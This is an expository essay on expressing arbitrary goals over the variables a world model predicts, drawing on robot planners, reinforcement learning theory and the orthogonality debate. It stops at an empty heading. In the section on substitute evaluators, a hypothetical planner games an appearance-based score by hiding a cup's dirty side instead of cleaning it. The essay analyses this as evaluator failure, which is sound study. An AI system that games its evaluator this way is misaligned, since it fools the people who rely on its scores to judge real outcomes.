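# Expressing an arbitrary goal in the variables a world model predicts

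## What is a planning wrapper, and where does its goal come from?

A world model forecasts how an environment will change. Many world models take an action as part of their input. For example, given a camera image of a kitchen and a planned movement of a robot's arm, such a model predicts the images the camera would record next. Engineers can turn this kind of model into an agent without retraining it by adding a planning wrapper. This software proposes several plans, uses the model to forecast the result of each, scores the forecasts, and carries out the plan with the best score. The world model inside the wrapper is called the predictor.

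The wrapper has two parts. A planner proposes plans and keeps the one with the best score. An evaluator assigns the scores, and the goal normally enters here. The evaluator may be a formula, a trained network, a person looking at the forecasts, or a judge. A judge is a language model with the goal in its prompt. It can also be a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text.

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a current robot system with all of these parts. A vision-language model serves as the evaluator and as part of the planner. It reads the task description and proposes simple moves, such as a grasp or a release. A controller turns the moves into joint motions, and a video model generates the camera frames that would follow. The vision-language model then checks the frames for problems. For example, if the gripper is about to hit the rim of a basket,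 it raises the target position. Next, the system generates a future for each position in a grid of nearby positions. The vision-language model ranks these futures by how well they serve the task, the robot executes the top one, and the cycle repeats.

### The rule

Written as a formula, the choice is:

> a* = argmax over a of E[U(y) | a]

Here a is a candidate action or a whole plan, and y is the forecast, which consists of the values of the predicted variables. These may be pixels, internal codes or sentences. The objective U turns a forecast into a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The bar means "given", so E[U(y) | a] is the average score over the possible outcomes of action a, weighted by their predicted probability. "Argmax over a" picks the action with the highest average, and a* is that action. Some engineers minimize a cost instead, which is the same rule with the sign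 flipped. The planner in *Grounded World Model* (2026), for example, selects the action sequence with the minimum cost.

A household robot has a predictor that forecasts camera frames. Its owner wants the cup on the shelf, so U is 1 if the last frame shows the cup there and 0 otherwise. The predictor generates ten possible futures for each of two plans. The cup ends up on the shelf in nine of the slow plan's futures and six of the fast plan's, so U averages 0.9 for the slow plan and 0.6 for the fast one, and the robot chooses the slow plan. If the owner wanted the cup in the sink instead, only U would have to change. The robot could keep the same predictor and even reuse the twenty futures it has already generated.

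That reuse is the main attraction of the design, and Zhang and colleagues analyze it mathematically. They compare a planner with an imitator, which copies an expert's actions, over a set of tasks that share the same physics and differ only in their reward (the usual term for the objective in this literature). After K training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are, because each observation of how the world responds to an action helps with all of them. The imitator has to divide its K episodes among the tasks, since an expert demonstration helps only with the task it demonstrates, and in the worst case its average shortfall grows with the number of tasks.

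But the theorem requires something that can score outcomes on tasks the system wasn't trained for. A planner that has to learn each task's reward separately from data incurs the same penalty as the imitator. In *World Action Planner*, the judge meets this requirement. The predictor is therefore easy to share among goals only if evaluators for those goals are already easy to obtain.

A better predictor does not make up for a missing or faulty evaluator. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), which describes another robot planner, notes that accurate prediction alone does not determine whether a future state serves the task. The company 1X (2026) gives an example from its humanoid home robot, NEO. When 1X prompted its video model with "pull tissue", the model occasionally generated a video of the robot picking up the tissue box. The physics in such a video can be correct even though the robot does the wrong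 thing. When 1X generated eight videos and executed the best one, the success rate on this task rose from 30% to 45%. A person can choose the best video, and 1X suggests that a vision-language model could do so instead.

This is weak evidence about evaluators in general. It comes from a single task, and 1X's model is not a pure predictor, because a text prompt stating the goal already shapes the videos before one of the eight is chosen.

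Zhang and colleagues also bound how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one. The bound is a sum that includes a term for how finely the planner searches, a term for a first proposal too far off to correct, and separate terms for errors in the predictor, the judge's feedback and the judge's ranking. Trying more candidates shrinks the search term but not the errors in the predictor and judge. They note that this is a bound, not a measurement. In their analysis, no term can be dropped in general, so a flawless predictor with a poor judge can still pick a poor action.

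### Armstrong's oracle

The same construction appears in an older argument about machines far more capable than any robot. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013) defended a narrower version. One opposing view he describes is that every superintelligence humans might design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

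Armstrong replies with a thought experiment about an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. He supposes that people can build a superintelligent oracle, which accurately tells them the likely consequences of a policy or decision, and also an AI of human ability that has some goal G. If the human-level AI asks the oracle what each available action would lead to, and takes the action that best accomplishes G, the two together form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who holds that no superintelligence could have G must therefore hold that nobody could build the oracle. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because any superintelligence has to forecast the consequences of its own actions, and if the oracle were impossible, only agents with certain goals could have that general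 skill.

In the formula, the oracle supplies y for each a, and the human-level AI supplies U and makes the comparison. Only the forecasts are superhuman, so the pair judges what counts as achieving G only as well as a human-level mind would. The argument may seem circular, since it starts with an evaluator that already has G.

This setup also differs from the robot in the variables it predicts. Armstrong's oracle answers human questions, so its forecast variables are in effect sentences in human vocabulary. The human-level AI can ask whether the guest will feel welcome and get an answer. The robot's predictor outputs frames, which still have to be interpreted to tell whether the guest will feel welcome. The oracle does that interpretation before the evaluator starts.

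Armstrong's claim excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. It also requires goals to be "of feasible complexity". A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check each time, would cripple any agent that had it. A planning wrapper reaches this limit early because it has to compute U for every candidate on every cycle.

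Measurement is the more troublesome restriction. One of his arguments about human-level AIs is that designers can combine algorithms to get an AI with any "easily measurable goal". His method is to put one subroutine in charge of the rest of the AI, which it punishes or erases when the goal isn't being met. That subroutine need not be particularly intelligent, he writes; it simply needs to be able to establish whether its goals are being met. For a cup on a shelf that is a modest demand. For a guest's feelings it is most of the problem. By the end of the same section his claim has widened to "any human-comprehensible goal", which is a much larger class, since plenty of things are easy to understand and hard to measure. (In fairness, some of his other arguments there don't go through measurement at all. One is that designers could copy a human being who already has the goal.)

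He writes that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, but adds in footnote 6 that measuring a goal raises subtle issues related to the symbol grounding problem, which he will ignore in the paper. That is a fair way to keep the subject manageable in a paper about whether intelligence restricts goals, but someone who has to build the evaluator must deal with those issues.

### Symbol grounding

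In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. A classical computer program manipulates symbols according to their shape. People can interpret the symbols as standing for horses or cups, but then the meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, and the learner never finds out what any of them is about.

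Harnad's remedy was to build symbols from sensory input. A system would first form analogue copies of that input, then use them to learn detectors for the features that separate, say, horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" would attach to the detector's output, and more complex descriptions would combine such names. He warned against treating the connection to the world as something to add at the end, because picking out what symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

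An engineer can easily write "clean(cup) = 1" into the robot's objective, but the line has no effect until another component computes a value for "clean(cup)" from the frames. That component determines what the robot will actually pursue.

Philosophers still disagree about whether modern language models have solved the grounding problem. These models compute over vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem arises for vectors. They conclude that some language models, especially those tuned on human feedback, stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world for their outputs to be about it. They add that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, disagree. They argue that the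 models have no direct access to the world and get around the problem by using content that humans have already grounded.

The robot's owner only needs the score to go up when the cup is cleaner, so borrowed meaning may well be enough for a planning wrapper, even if "clean" has no intrinsic meaning for the judge. But the disagreement still matters in practice, because Floridi and colleagues hold that hallucinations are intrinsic to the architecture. They count an output as a hallucination when it goes beyond what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable content. If they are right, a judge of this kind will sometimes score a dirty cup as clean, even when the forecast is accurate.

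Interpreting some words in an instruction also depends on the predictor. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) uses the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", and argues that a robot may need knowledge of the physical and social world to interpret it. A predictor trained on data in which nothing breaks can't predict that the cup will break. Even if the predictor is good, the evaluator has to give the broken cup a low score.

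### The strong orthogonality thesis

Armstrong's thesis is about which agents can exist. In *Orthogonality Thesis* (last updated in 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, makes a stronger claim about how hard they are to make. He holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal". He imagines aliens who pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produces many. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same two problems and can solve them just as well. Yudkowsky writes U for the function that scores outcomes, as in the formula above.

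The thesis applies only to tractable goals, so it doesn't imply that a competent agent could exist for every goal we can describe. For example, nobody could work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible, however much they were paid, and nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The goal "the guest feels welcome" is tractable by the test of the paying aliens, since a well-paid person would do rather well at it. But that person has a lifetime's practice at noticing whether guests are comfortable, so the test assumes that the agent can judge the result as a human would. This assumption makes little difference for paperclips, because counting them is easy.

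Yudkowsky's thesis is also about the whole space of possible designs. He claims that at least one possible agent has the goal, and grants that particular architectures may not be able to take it on. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be functions of its sense data. A wrapper around a video predictor is also a particular architecture, so the thesis could be true even if this robot can't pursue its guest's comfort.

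Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer edition of the same article, includes a related doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He gives some weight to the possibility that only some tractable goals can stay stable in powerful systems, for instance because people can only supervise goals that are direct functions of sense data, though this isn't his leading hypothesis. In the comments, he calls Yudkowsky's 99% confidence much too high and says that if orthogonality fails, he expects it to fail for human values well before paperclips. Neither offers experimental evidence.

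### Three goals for one robot

Back to the household robot, then, whose predictor forecasts camera frames and nothing else. Its owner may give it any of three goals.

Evaluating the goal "the cup is on the shelf" requires a way to find the cup and the shelf in a frame, and a test of whether the cup rests on the shelf. The camera also has to be pointing at the shelf when the clip ends. If these requirements are met, U is a short geometric formula, and two people looking at the same frame will nearly always agree on its value.

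The goal "the cup is clean" is harder to express, because frames can show stains but not bacteria or the inside of an upside-down cup. Suppose one plan washes the cup with soap, another wipes it with a used dishcloth, and the final frames look the same. An evaluator that receives only those frames must give both plans the same score. The engineers could give the evaluator the whole clip and have it reward hot water and detergent. It would then need information about what makes cups clean, and it would be scoring a method that usually works rather than the result. Or they could add a sensor and train the predictor to forecast its readings. Either way, somebody has to set the standard, because a laboratory needs cleaner cups than a tea drinker does.

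"The guest feels welcome" describes a feeling, which a camera can't record. The frames may show a smile, or a coat that is still on after twenty minutes, but not what anyone says. The evaluator would have to infer feelings from faces and behaviour, allowing for guests who smile out of politeness. It would also need a view of what counts as being welcome. If the robot leaves a guest alone with a book for an hour, people who agree on every fact about that hour can still disagree about whether the robot was considerate or neglectful.

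These cases raise two separate questions about any goal given to a wrapped predictor. The first is whether the goal can be written in the forecast variables, either directly as a formula or through an evaluator that can read them. The second is whether scoring the forecasts requires value judgement or only factual knowledge, including knowledge of what people value. Armstrong's construction assumes that anyone can supply an evaluator for any G, and how far that holds depends on both answers.

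## Which goals can be written over a given set of predicted variables?

An evaluator that receives only the final camera frame can't distinguish a clean cup from a dirty one that looks the same in that frame. This kind of limit determines which goals an engineer can write exactly over a given set of variables.

Call a complete course of events a history, h. It includes everything that happens, whether or not a sensor records it. The map m takes each history to the values of the forecast variables, so m(h) might be the last frame the camera would record. The goal U gives each history a number, while the evaluator computes some function f of the forecast variables alone. The evaluator expresses the goal exactly if

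> U(h) = f(m(h)) for every history h.

Such an f exists if and only if U has the same value for any two histories with the same forecast. If f exists and m(h₁) = m(h₂), then U(h₁) = f(m(h₁)) = f(m(h₂)) = U(h₂). Conversely, if U has the same value for all histories that share a forecast, we can define f(y) as the value of U for the histories whose forecast is y. Then U(h) = f(m(h)) for every history h.

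If an engineer adds variables to the predicted set, every goal that could be written before can still be written, and some new ones may become possible. The same is true if a new set replaces the old one, as long as the new variables determine the old ones.

Even when the condition holds, f may be hard to find. The condition is also stricter than planning requires, because a planner only has to rank the plans available to it. For example, if a robot has no way to hide a cup's dirty side, its evaluator doesn't need to distinguish a clean cup from one whose dirty side is hidden.

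### The best substitute, and how it fails

When U does vary among histories with the same forecast, engineers have to settle for an approximation. The usual choice is the average of U over the histories that share a forecast, written E[U | m]. Call this function g. Among all functions of the forecast variables, g has the smallest mean squared error. For any other candidate f,

> E[(U − f(m))²] = E[(U − g(m))²] + E[(g(m) − f(m))²].

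The cross term vanishes because, within each group, U − g(m) averages to zero and g(m) − f(m) is constant. Only the last term depends on f, and it is smallest when f equals g. With enough data, a network trained with squared error to predict from a frame whether a cup is clean will approximate g.

But g is an average over the histories in the data, so it depends on the behaviour that produced them. Suppose that in past data a cup that looks clean is clean 95% of the time, and a cup that looks dirty is clean 10% of the time. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The evaluator therefore scores a clean-looking cup 0.95 and a dirty-looking one 0.10. The robot can either wash the cup or turn it so that the dirty side faces away from the camera.

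| Plan | Chance the cup looks clean | Chance the cup is clean | Substitute's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the cup | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865 |
| Turn the dirty side away | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.9415 |

The planner turns the cup. The predictor correctly forecast how often each plan leads to a clean-looking cup, but the substitute scores washing 0.035 too low and turning about 0.89 too high. In the past data, a clean look was good evidence of a clean cup, presumably because most people who wanted a clean-looking cup washed it. The substitute scores a plan correctly if clean and dirty looks are as informative under that plan as they were in the data. This condition fails when the planner turns the cup.

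Collecting data on turned cups and refitting the evaluator may not stop the planner from turning the cup. Suppose the engineers record 100 washed cups and 100 turned ones, and every clean cup looks clean. Then 189 cups look clean, of which 95 are clean, and the 11 that look dirty are all dirty. The new evaluator scores a clean-looking cup 95/189, or about 0.50, and a dirty-looking cup 0. Washing now scores 0.45 and turning 0.50, so the planner still turns the cup.

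More data of this kind can't change the ranking, because the evaluator receives only whether the cup looks clean. Turning makes cups look clean more often than washing does, so any evaluator that scores clean-looking cups higher will rank turning first. The engineers need another variable. If the forecast covers the whole clip, the evaluator can score washed and turned cups separately. In the new data, all 90 washed cups that look clean are clean, compared with 5 of the 99 turned cups that look clean. Washing then scores 0.90 and turning scores 0.05.

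### Goals about what happens along the way

The whole clip helps because it records how the cup came to look clean. Other goals are themselves about what happens along the way, such as carrying a cup across the room without putting it down. The last frame doesn't show whether the robot did that.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, usually handles goals over time by giving a reward at every step and adding the rewards up. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks such a reward can express. They considered tasks specified in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories (sequences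 of states and actions). Both kinds of ranking can leave some pairs uncompared. For each kind of specification, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

One example is an agent on a grid whose task is "always move the same direction". The state is the agent's position (x, y), and the four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward ranks these four above all other policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every cell. An agent that goes left in one cell and up in the next takes a best action each time, so it is also optimal, even though it changes direction.

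Abel and colleagues also tested how often a task can't be expressed as a Markov reward. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share that did fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments, and people don't specify household tasks by drawing policies at random. The experiment does show that the failures aren't limited to a few contrived cases.

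Another of their counterexamples seems less troubling. In it, the designer accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches, so both policies produce the same histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which discusses these counterexamples, treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. On that reading, the designer has no preference between these two policies for a reward to express.

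Enlarging the state makes the same-direction task expressible. If the state includes the direction of the previous move, the designer can subtract a point whenever the agent changes direction, and the optimal policies are then exactly those that never turn. A reward machine does this more generally. It is a small automaton that tracks relevant past events, and the reward can depend on the automaton's current state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't.

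In the terms of the condition above, the larger state is a finer m. A designer could let the reward depend on the entire history, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes such rewards hard to learn. A planning wrapper is better suited to this because it can forecast a complete rollout and score it as a whole. It can penalize a change of direction without any added mechanism, as long as the rollout is long enough to include the change.

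*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another solution, which is to use several Markov rewards together. They can always characterize a given set of deterministic policies, meaning policies without randomness. But the wrapper's rule maximizes a single number, so using several rewards would require a different rule for choosing plans.

Some goals can't be expressed however large the state is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward can make this the only optimal policy, and neither can scoring whole histories. The wrapper's rule averages scores over outcomes, so a random mixture of plans scores the average of its plans and can never beat the best of them. The goal concerns the probabilities with which the agent acts, which a single history doesn't contain.

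### Goals as weighted sums of features

A planner can apply any f to a rollout, but it has to search again whenever the goal changes. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to avoid that search. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that first learns from data without rewards and can then produce a good policy for a newly specified reward with no further planning or learning. Zero-shot methods can do the work in advance because they restrict the form of f.

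The approach called successor features assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced it. In simplified form, the assumption is

> r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_d φ_d(s).

Each feature φ is a number computed from the state s, such as the height of the cup, and the weights w specify the goal. For a given policy, the agent learns how much of each feature it will accumulate, counting later amounts for less. These expected totals are the successor features, ψ₁ to ψ_d. For any choice of weights, the value of an action under that policy is w₁ψ₁ + … + w_dψ_d. Evaluating the policy on a new goal takes d multiplications and a sum. Later versions also train a family of policies, one for each set of weights, so that the agent already has a good policy when it is given new weights.

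*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and calls this "not restrictive" because one of the features can be the reward itself. Including it requires knowing the goal before training. If the goal is chosen later, the features are already fixed, and the method guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of them.

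When a reward is outside the span of the features, the agent uses the nearest weighted sum of them. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes a method that projects the reward onto the features and applies the policy it has already computed for the projected reward. This projection is the mean-square substitute restricted to weighted sums, and it depends on the training data in the same way.

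This limit can rule out a goal even when the variables contain all the necessary information. Touati and colleagues tested an agent in a maze whose features were its coordinates x and y. These describe the agent's position completely, so the exact condition holds for every goal about position. But a weighted sum ax + by is highest at an edge of the maze, so no choice of a and b gives a spot in the middle more reward than everywhere else. As a result, the agent couldn't learn to reach arbitrary goals.

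Other features do much better. Suppose the agent moves around a ring of n positions. The cosine and sine of its angle are enough to make any position the goal, because some weighted sum of the two peaks there. On a grid with k dimensions and n positions along each, 2k features cover all nᵏ goal positions. Whether a goal is expressible under such a method therefore depends on how the features encode information as well as on what information they contain.

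### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features or a method for learning them. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed learning them from the dynamics of the environment. Their agent learns a forward representation F and a backward representation B, which each produce a list of d numbers. The sum of the lists' entry-by-entry products approximates how much time the agent will spend in a later state if it starts from a given state and action and follows a given policy, relative to how common that later state is in the training data.

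To set a goal, a designer computes a list z by averaging the reward r(s) times B(s) over the states in the data. The agent then takes the action with the largest F·z, where F also depends on z. Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B fit the dynamics exactly, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward. The designer can also combine goals after training. When z was the B of a target minus a multiple of the B of each forbidden place, the agent reached the target and avoided those places. It went to the nearer of two targets when z was the sum of their B values.

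But an exact fit is seldom possible. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that a list of d numbers can't preserve everything about a reward: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." For such a reward, the products r(s)B(s) average to zero, so z is all zeros, as if the designer had specified no goal.

Broad spatial patterns in the reward should survive, but local details should blur. With d = 25 in a grid maze, the agent often stopped right beside its goal. It would probably do much worse with a reward that alternates between +1 and −1 on neighbouring floor tiles, since smooth features can't represent it.

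A designer who knows which part of the state matters can train B on that part alone. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, Touati and Ollivier used only the player's position for B, while F still received the screen. The agent can then pursue any goal that is a function of that position, even one that isn't a weighted sum of x and y. But B can't express goals that depend on where the monsters are, because it is the same for any two screens with the player in the same place.

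Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, an exact representation requires d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions. That minimum is 400 for a grid of 100 cells with four moves, and infinite for a robot that moves continuously. With any smaller d, the error in the predicted value of the best actions is arbitrarily large for some rewards, so the guarantee for "all rewards" no longer holds. A large error in value doesn't necessarily lead to a bad action, however, since multiplying a reward by a thousand also multiplies the error but leaves the best action unchanged.

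These methods nevertheless do fairly well on standard tests. Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward agents on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated body walk, run or jump. On average, they reached 81% of the performance of agents trained separately for each task. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the worst reward anyone could choose. The 13 tasks all involve position and movement, which smooth features suit, so a good average on them is poor evidence about other kinds of goals.

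### What recent work reports

Current papers often call these agents behavioral foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a model as giving near-optimal policies for "any given reward function", but in the models it uses, each task is still a weighted sum of learned features.

In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that fall outside the span. Least squares, the usual way of fitting the weights, keeps the average error small over all the training states. If only a few states have a high reward, the fit can be good almost everywhere and still be wrong about the states the agent is supposed to reach. They also proved that the loss from using the fitted reward is at most its largest error times a measure of how differently the optimal policies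 for the true and fitted rewards distribute their time over the states, so an inaccurate reward does no harm if both policies spend the same share of their time in each state.

Their method starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. On a benchmark of navigation and manipulation tasks, it raised the average success rate for all five sets of features they tested, in one case from 32.6% to 45.3%.

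One of their tests separates the choice of features from the fit. In a single maze, they trained one type of feature, varying the number of features, d, while keeping the number of reward samples fixed. Least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500. The adjusted weights still reached 79.6% with 500. The 500 features could therefore support a good policy, but least squares failed to find the weights for it. An engineer who adds variables to widen the range of goals may also need a better way to fit each goal to them.

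Zheng and colleagues changed the training instead. In the original method, F and the policies depend on each other, and training failed to converge to an exact solution in a test environment with only three states. Their variant learns F and B for a single fixed policy, the one that produced the data. It converged in the test environment and improved performance on the benchmarks by 24% on average. But it takes only one step of improvement over the data policy, so it may fall short on goals that need several.

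*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) covers goals given as general utilities, which can score the whole distribution of states an agent visits. A sum of rewards can't always express such a score. The method learns stochastic policies and then searches among them for one that suits the utility. Recovering every stochastic policy would require infinitely many dimensions, so in practice the search covers a narrower set.

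These limits on form don't apply to a planner that scores full rollouts. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists general world models combined with planning as a separate route to zero-shot performance. Such a planner can use any function f of the predicted variables, but it has to run a new search for every goal.

### Models trained for one reward

That freedom is of little use if the model learned its variables to serve a single goal. MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games and Atari video games without being told the rules, plans with a model of this kind. Its designers trained the model to predict future rewards, values and actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that they did not train it to reconstruct observations perfectly. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. MuZero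 searches through the model's internal codes, which need not correspond to a recognizable board or screen.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) gave the theory behind such models. A Bellman update revises the estimated value of a state by combining the immediate reward with the estimated value of the states that follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every pairing of the two. A model can therefore be much simpler than the environment and still support the same plans. The paper presents this as an advantage for agents with limited capacity, which it is when the task is fixed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

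Leaving out details that don't affect the original goal becomes a problem when the goal changes. Suppose a game awards ten points for leaving a room by either a red door or a blue door, and the choice of door affects nothing later in the game. A value-equivalent model can use the same code for both exits, since the reward and the future value are the same. If it does, a new goal of leaving by the red door gives different values of U to two histories that share a forecast, so by the condition at the start of this section no f can express it. The designers would have to retrain the model even if it performed well at the original game.

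The model might still encode the colour of the door by accident. In chess, for example, almost every piece can affect the result, so codes that predict the result well probably hold a great deal about the board. An engineer could test for the colour by training a small network to read it from the codes. But training the model does not require the codes to preserve the colour, or to carry it through a rollout of several steps.

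Even a goal that the codes can express may be hard to plan for. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies that weren't encountered in training. In normal use, MuZero's learned policy compensates by steering the search toward actions for which the model is more accurate. With a new goal, the planner would need to explore unfamiliar actions, but the learned policy would keep steering it toward the old goal.

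Training on more goals reduces the problem, because each additional reward can force the model to keep a distinction it might otherwise drop. If the designers had included one reward for each door, the model would have needed different codes for the two exits.

### Four kinds of forecast compared

Pixel predictions and text predictions leave out different information. Camera frames record the exact position of a cup but not the guest's opinion of the tea. A text forecast can state that opinion, but an evaluator that receives only the text must give the same score to every history the text fits. For example, "The cup is on the shelf" fits both a cup in the middle of the shelf and one about to fall off. Other models predict latent states, which are internal codes, and the goals that can be written over these codes depend on what information training made them preserve.

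| What the predictor forecasts | Goals it can carry | Goals it loses | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Anything the forecast frames settle, such as where a visible cup stands | Hidden facts, such as bacteria on the cup, and events outside the view or after the clip ends | An evaluator that can interpret images |
| Latent states | Anything the codes preserve; only weighted sums of features, if the method relies on them | Details that the training allowed the codes to drop | An evaluator that can read the codes, or weights fitted to examples of the reward |
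| Value for one task | The task whose reward shaped the training | Any distinction that makes no difference to that task, such as which door the player used | Usually retraining, unless the codes happen to preserve what the goal needs |
| Text | Anything the sentences settle, including feelings if the forecast mentions them | Whatever the sentences leave out, often exact positions and small physical details | An evaluator that can interpret language, and forecasts that mention what the goal is about |

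## How does a picture of the desired result serve as a goal?

When a predictor forecasts camera frames, the evaluator has to interpret them. An easy way to do this is to give the planner a goal image, which is a picture of the desired result, and have it search for actions whose forecast matches the picture. The owner of the household robot would put the cup on the shelf, photograph it there, and return the cup to the table.

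### The planning loop

Most recent systems compare codes instead of raw pixels. An encoder, which is a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, produces a code z₀ for the present frame and a code z_g for the goal image. The predictor takes a code and an action and forecasts the next code. By feeding each forecast back in, it can follow a sequence of T actions to a last forecast, ẑ_T. The cost of the sequence is

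> C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The objective U is −C, so a new goal requires only a new picture.

The planner can't try every possible sequence of actions, so it usually searches with the cross-entropy method. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Encode the present frame and the goal image.
2. Draw a set of action sequences at random from a bell curve.
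3. Roll out each sequence with the predictor and compute its cost.
4. Keep the sequences with the lowest costs, and move and reshape the bell curve to fit them.
5. Draw new sequences from the new curve, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Execute the first action or first few actions, take a new frame, and start again.

In an invented example, the goal image shows the cup 8 cm to the right of its current position, and a plan is a single push. The planner tries to minimise the squared distance in centimetres between the cup and its target. It first draws pushes of −6, −2, 1, 4 and 7 cm, which give squared distances of 196, 100, 49, 16 and 1. It keeps the pushes of 4 and 7 cm and centres the next curve on their average, 5.5 cm, with a much smaller spread. It then draws pushes of 3.5, 5, 6, 7.5 and 8.5 cm. The best two average 8 cm, the correct push.

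Real plans contain several actions with several dimensions each, so they need many more draws. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) draw 300 sequences per round and keep the best 30. On one task they run 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts for each plan. They note that the method may not find the best plan and becomes harder to use with more action dimensions.

Replanning matters because the model's predictions are sometimes wrong. In a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door, Zhou and colleagues' agent reached its goal 74% of the time when it executed a whole plan without observing another frame, and 96% of the time when it replanned.

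### Visual Foresight

Earlier systems predicted pixels. Finn and Levine's *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016) combined video prediction with replanning on a robot that pushed objects, as described in *Transporters with Visual Foresight for Solving Unseen Rearrangement Tasks* (2022). *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) developed this into a broader system. The robot gathered its own training data by moving at random among hundreds of objects, without labels or rewards. The predictor estimates how each part of the previous frame will move, so it can forecast both the next frame and where any chosen point will end up.

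The simplest cost is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted image and a goal image. Ebert and colleagues found that large things such as the arm and its shadow dominate this cost. The planner often put the arm where the goal image showed it and ignored the smaller objects, so they developed three other ways to specify a goal.

With designated pixels, the user clicks a point on an object and then its destination. The planner minimizes the expected distance between the point and its destination, added up over the steps of the forecast. The user can ask for any object to move to a precise place in the camera's view, and the planner can ignore everything else in the frame. The user can also keep an obstacle still by choosing the same point as its start and destination. But a single camera can't fully specify a position in three dimensions, so lifting an object to a certain height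 required two cameras.

A goal image can make this more precise. The user marks the object in the image, and a second network, trained on the same data, finds the matching point in the current frame. The image mainly helps the robot track the object near its destination, while the marks still specify what should move. Tracking with this network raised the success rate on long pushes to 66%, from 20% when the robot relied on its predictor for tracking. Success meant ending within about 7.5 cm of the target.

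The third option is a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a frame shows success. The user supplies a few pictures of successful results, such as a fork to the right of a plate. These are too few to train the network from scratch, so Ebert and colleagues first trained it on examples of success and failure from many tasks. From these it learned that success usually depends on the relative positions of objects, not on the position of the arm. The user can then ask for a cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. To limit false positives, the planner rewards a forecast only if the classifier estimates a high probability of success.

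### Planning with learned codes

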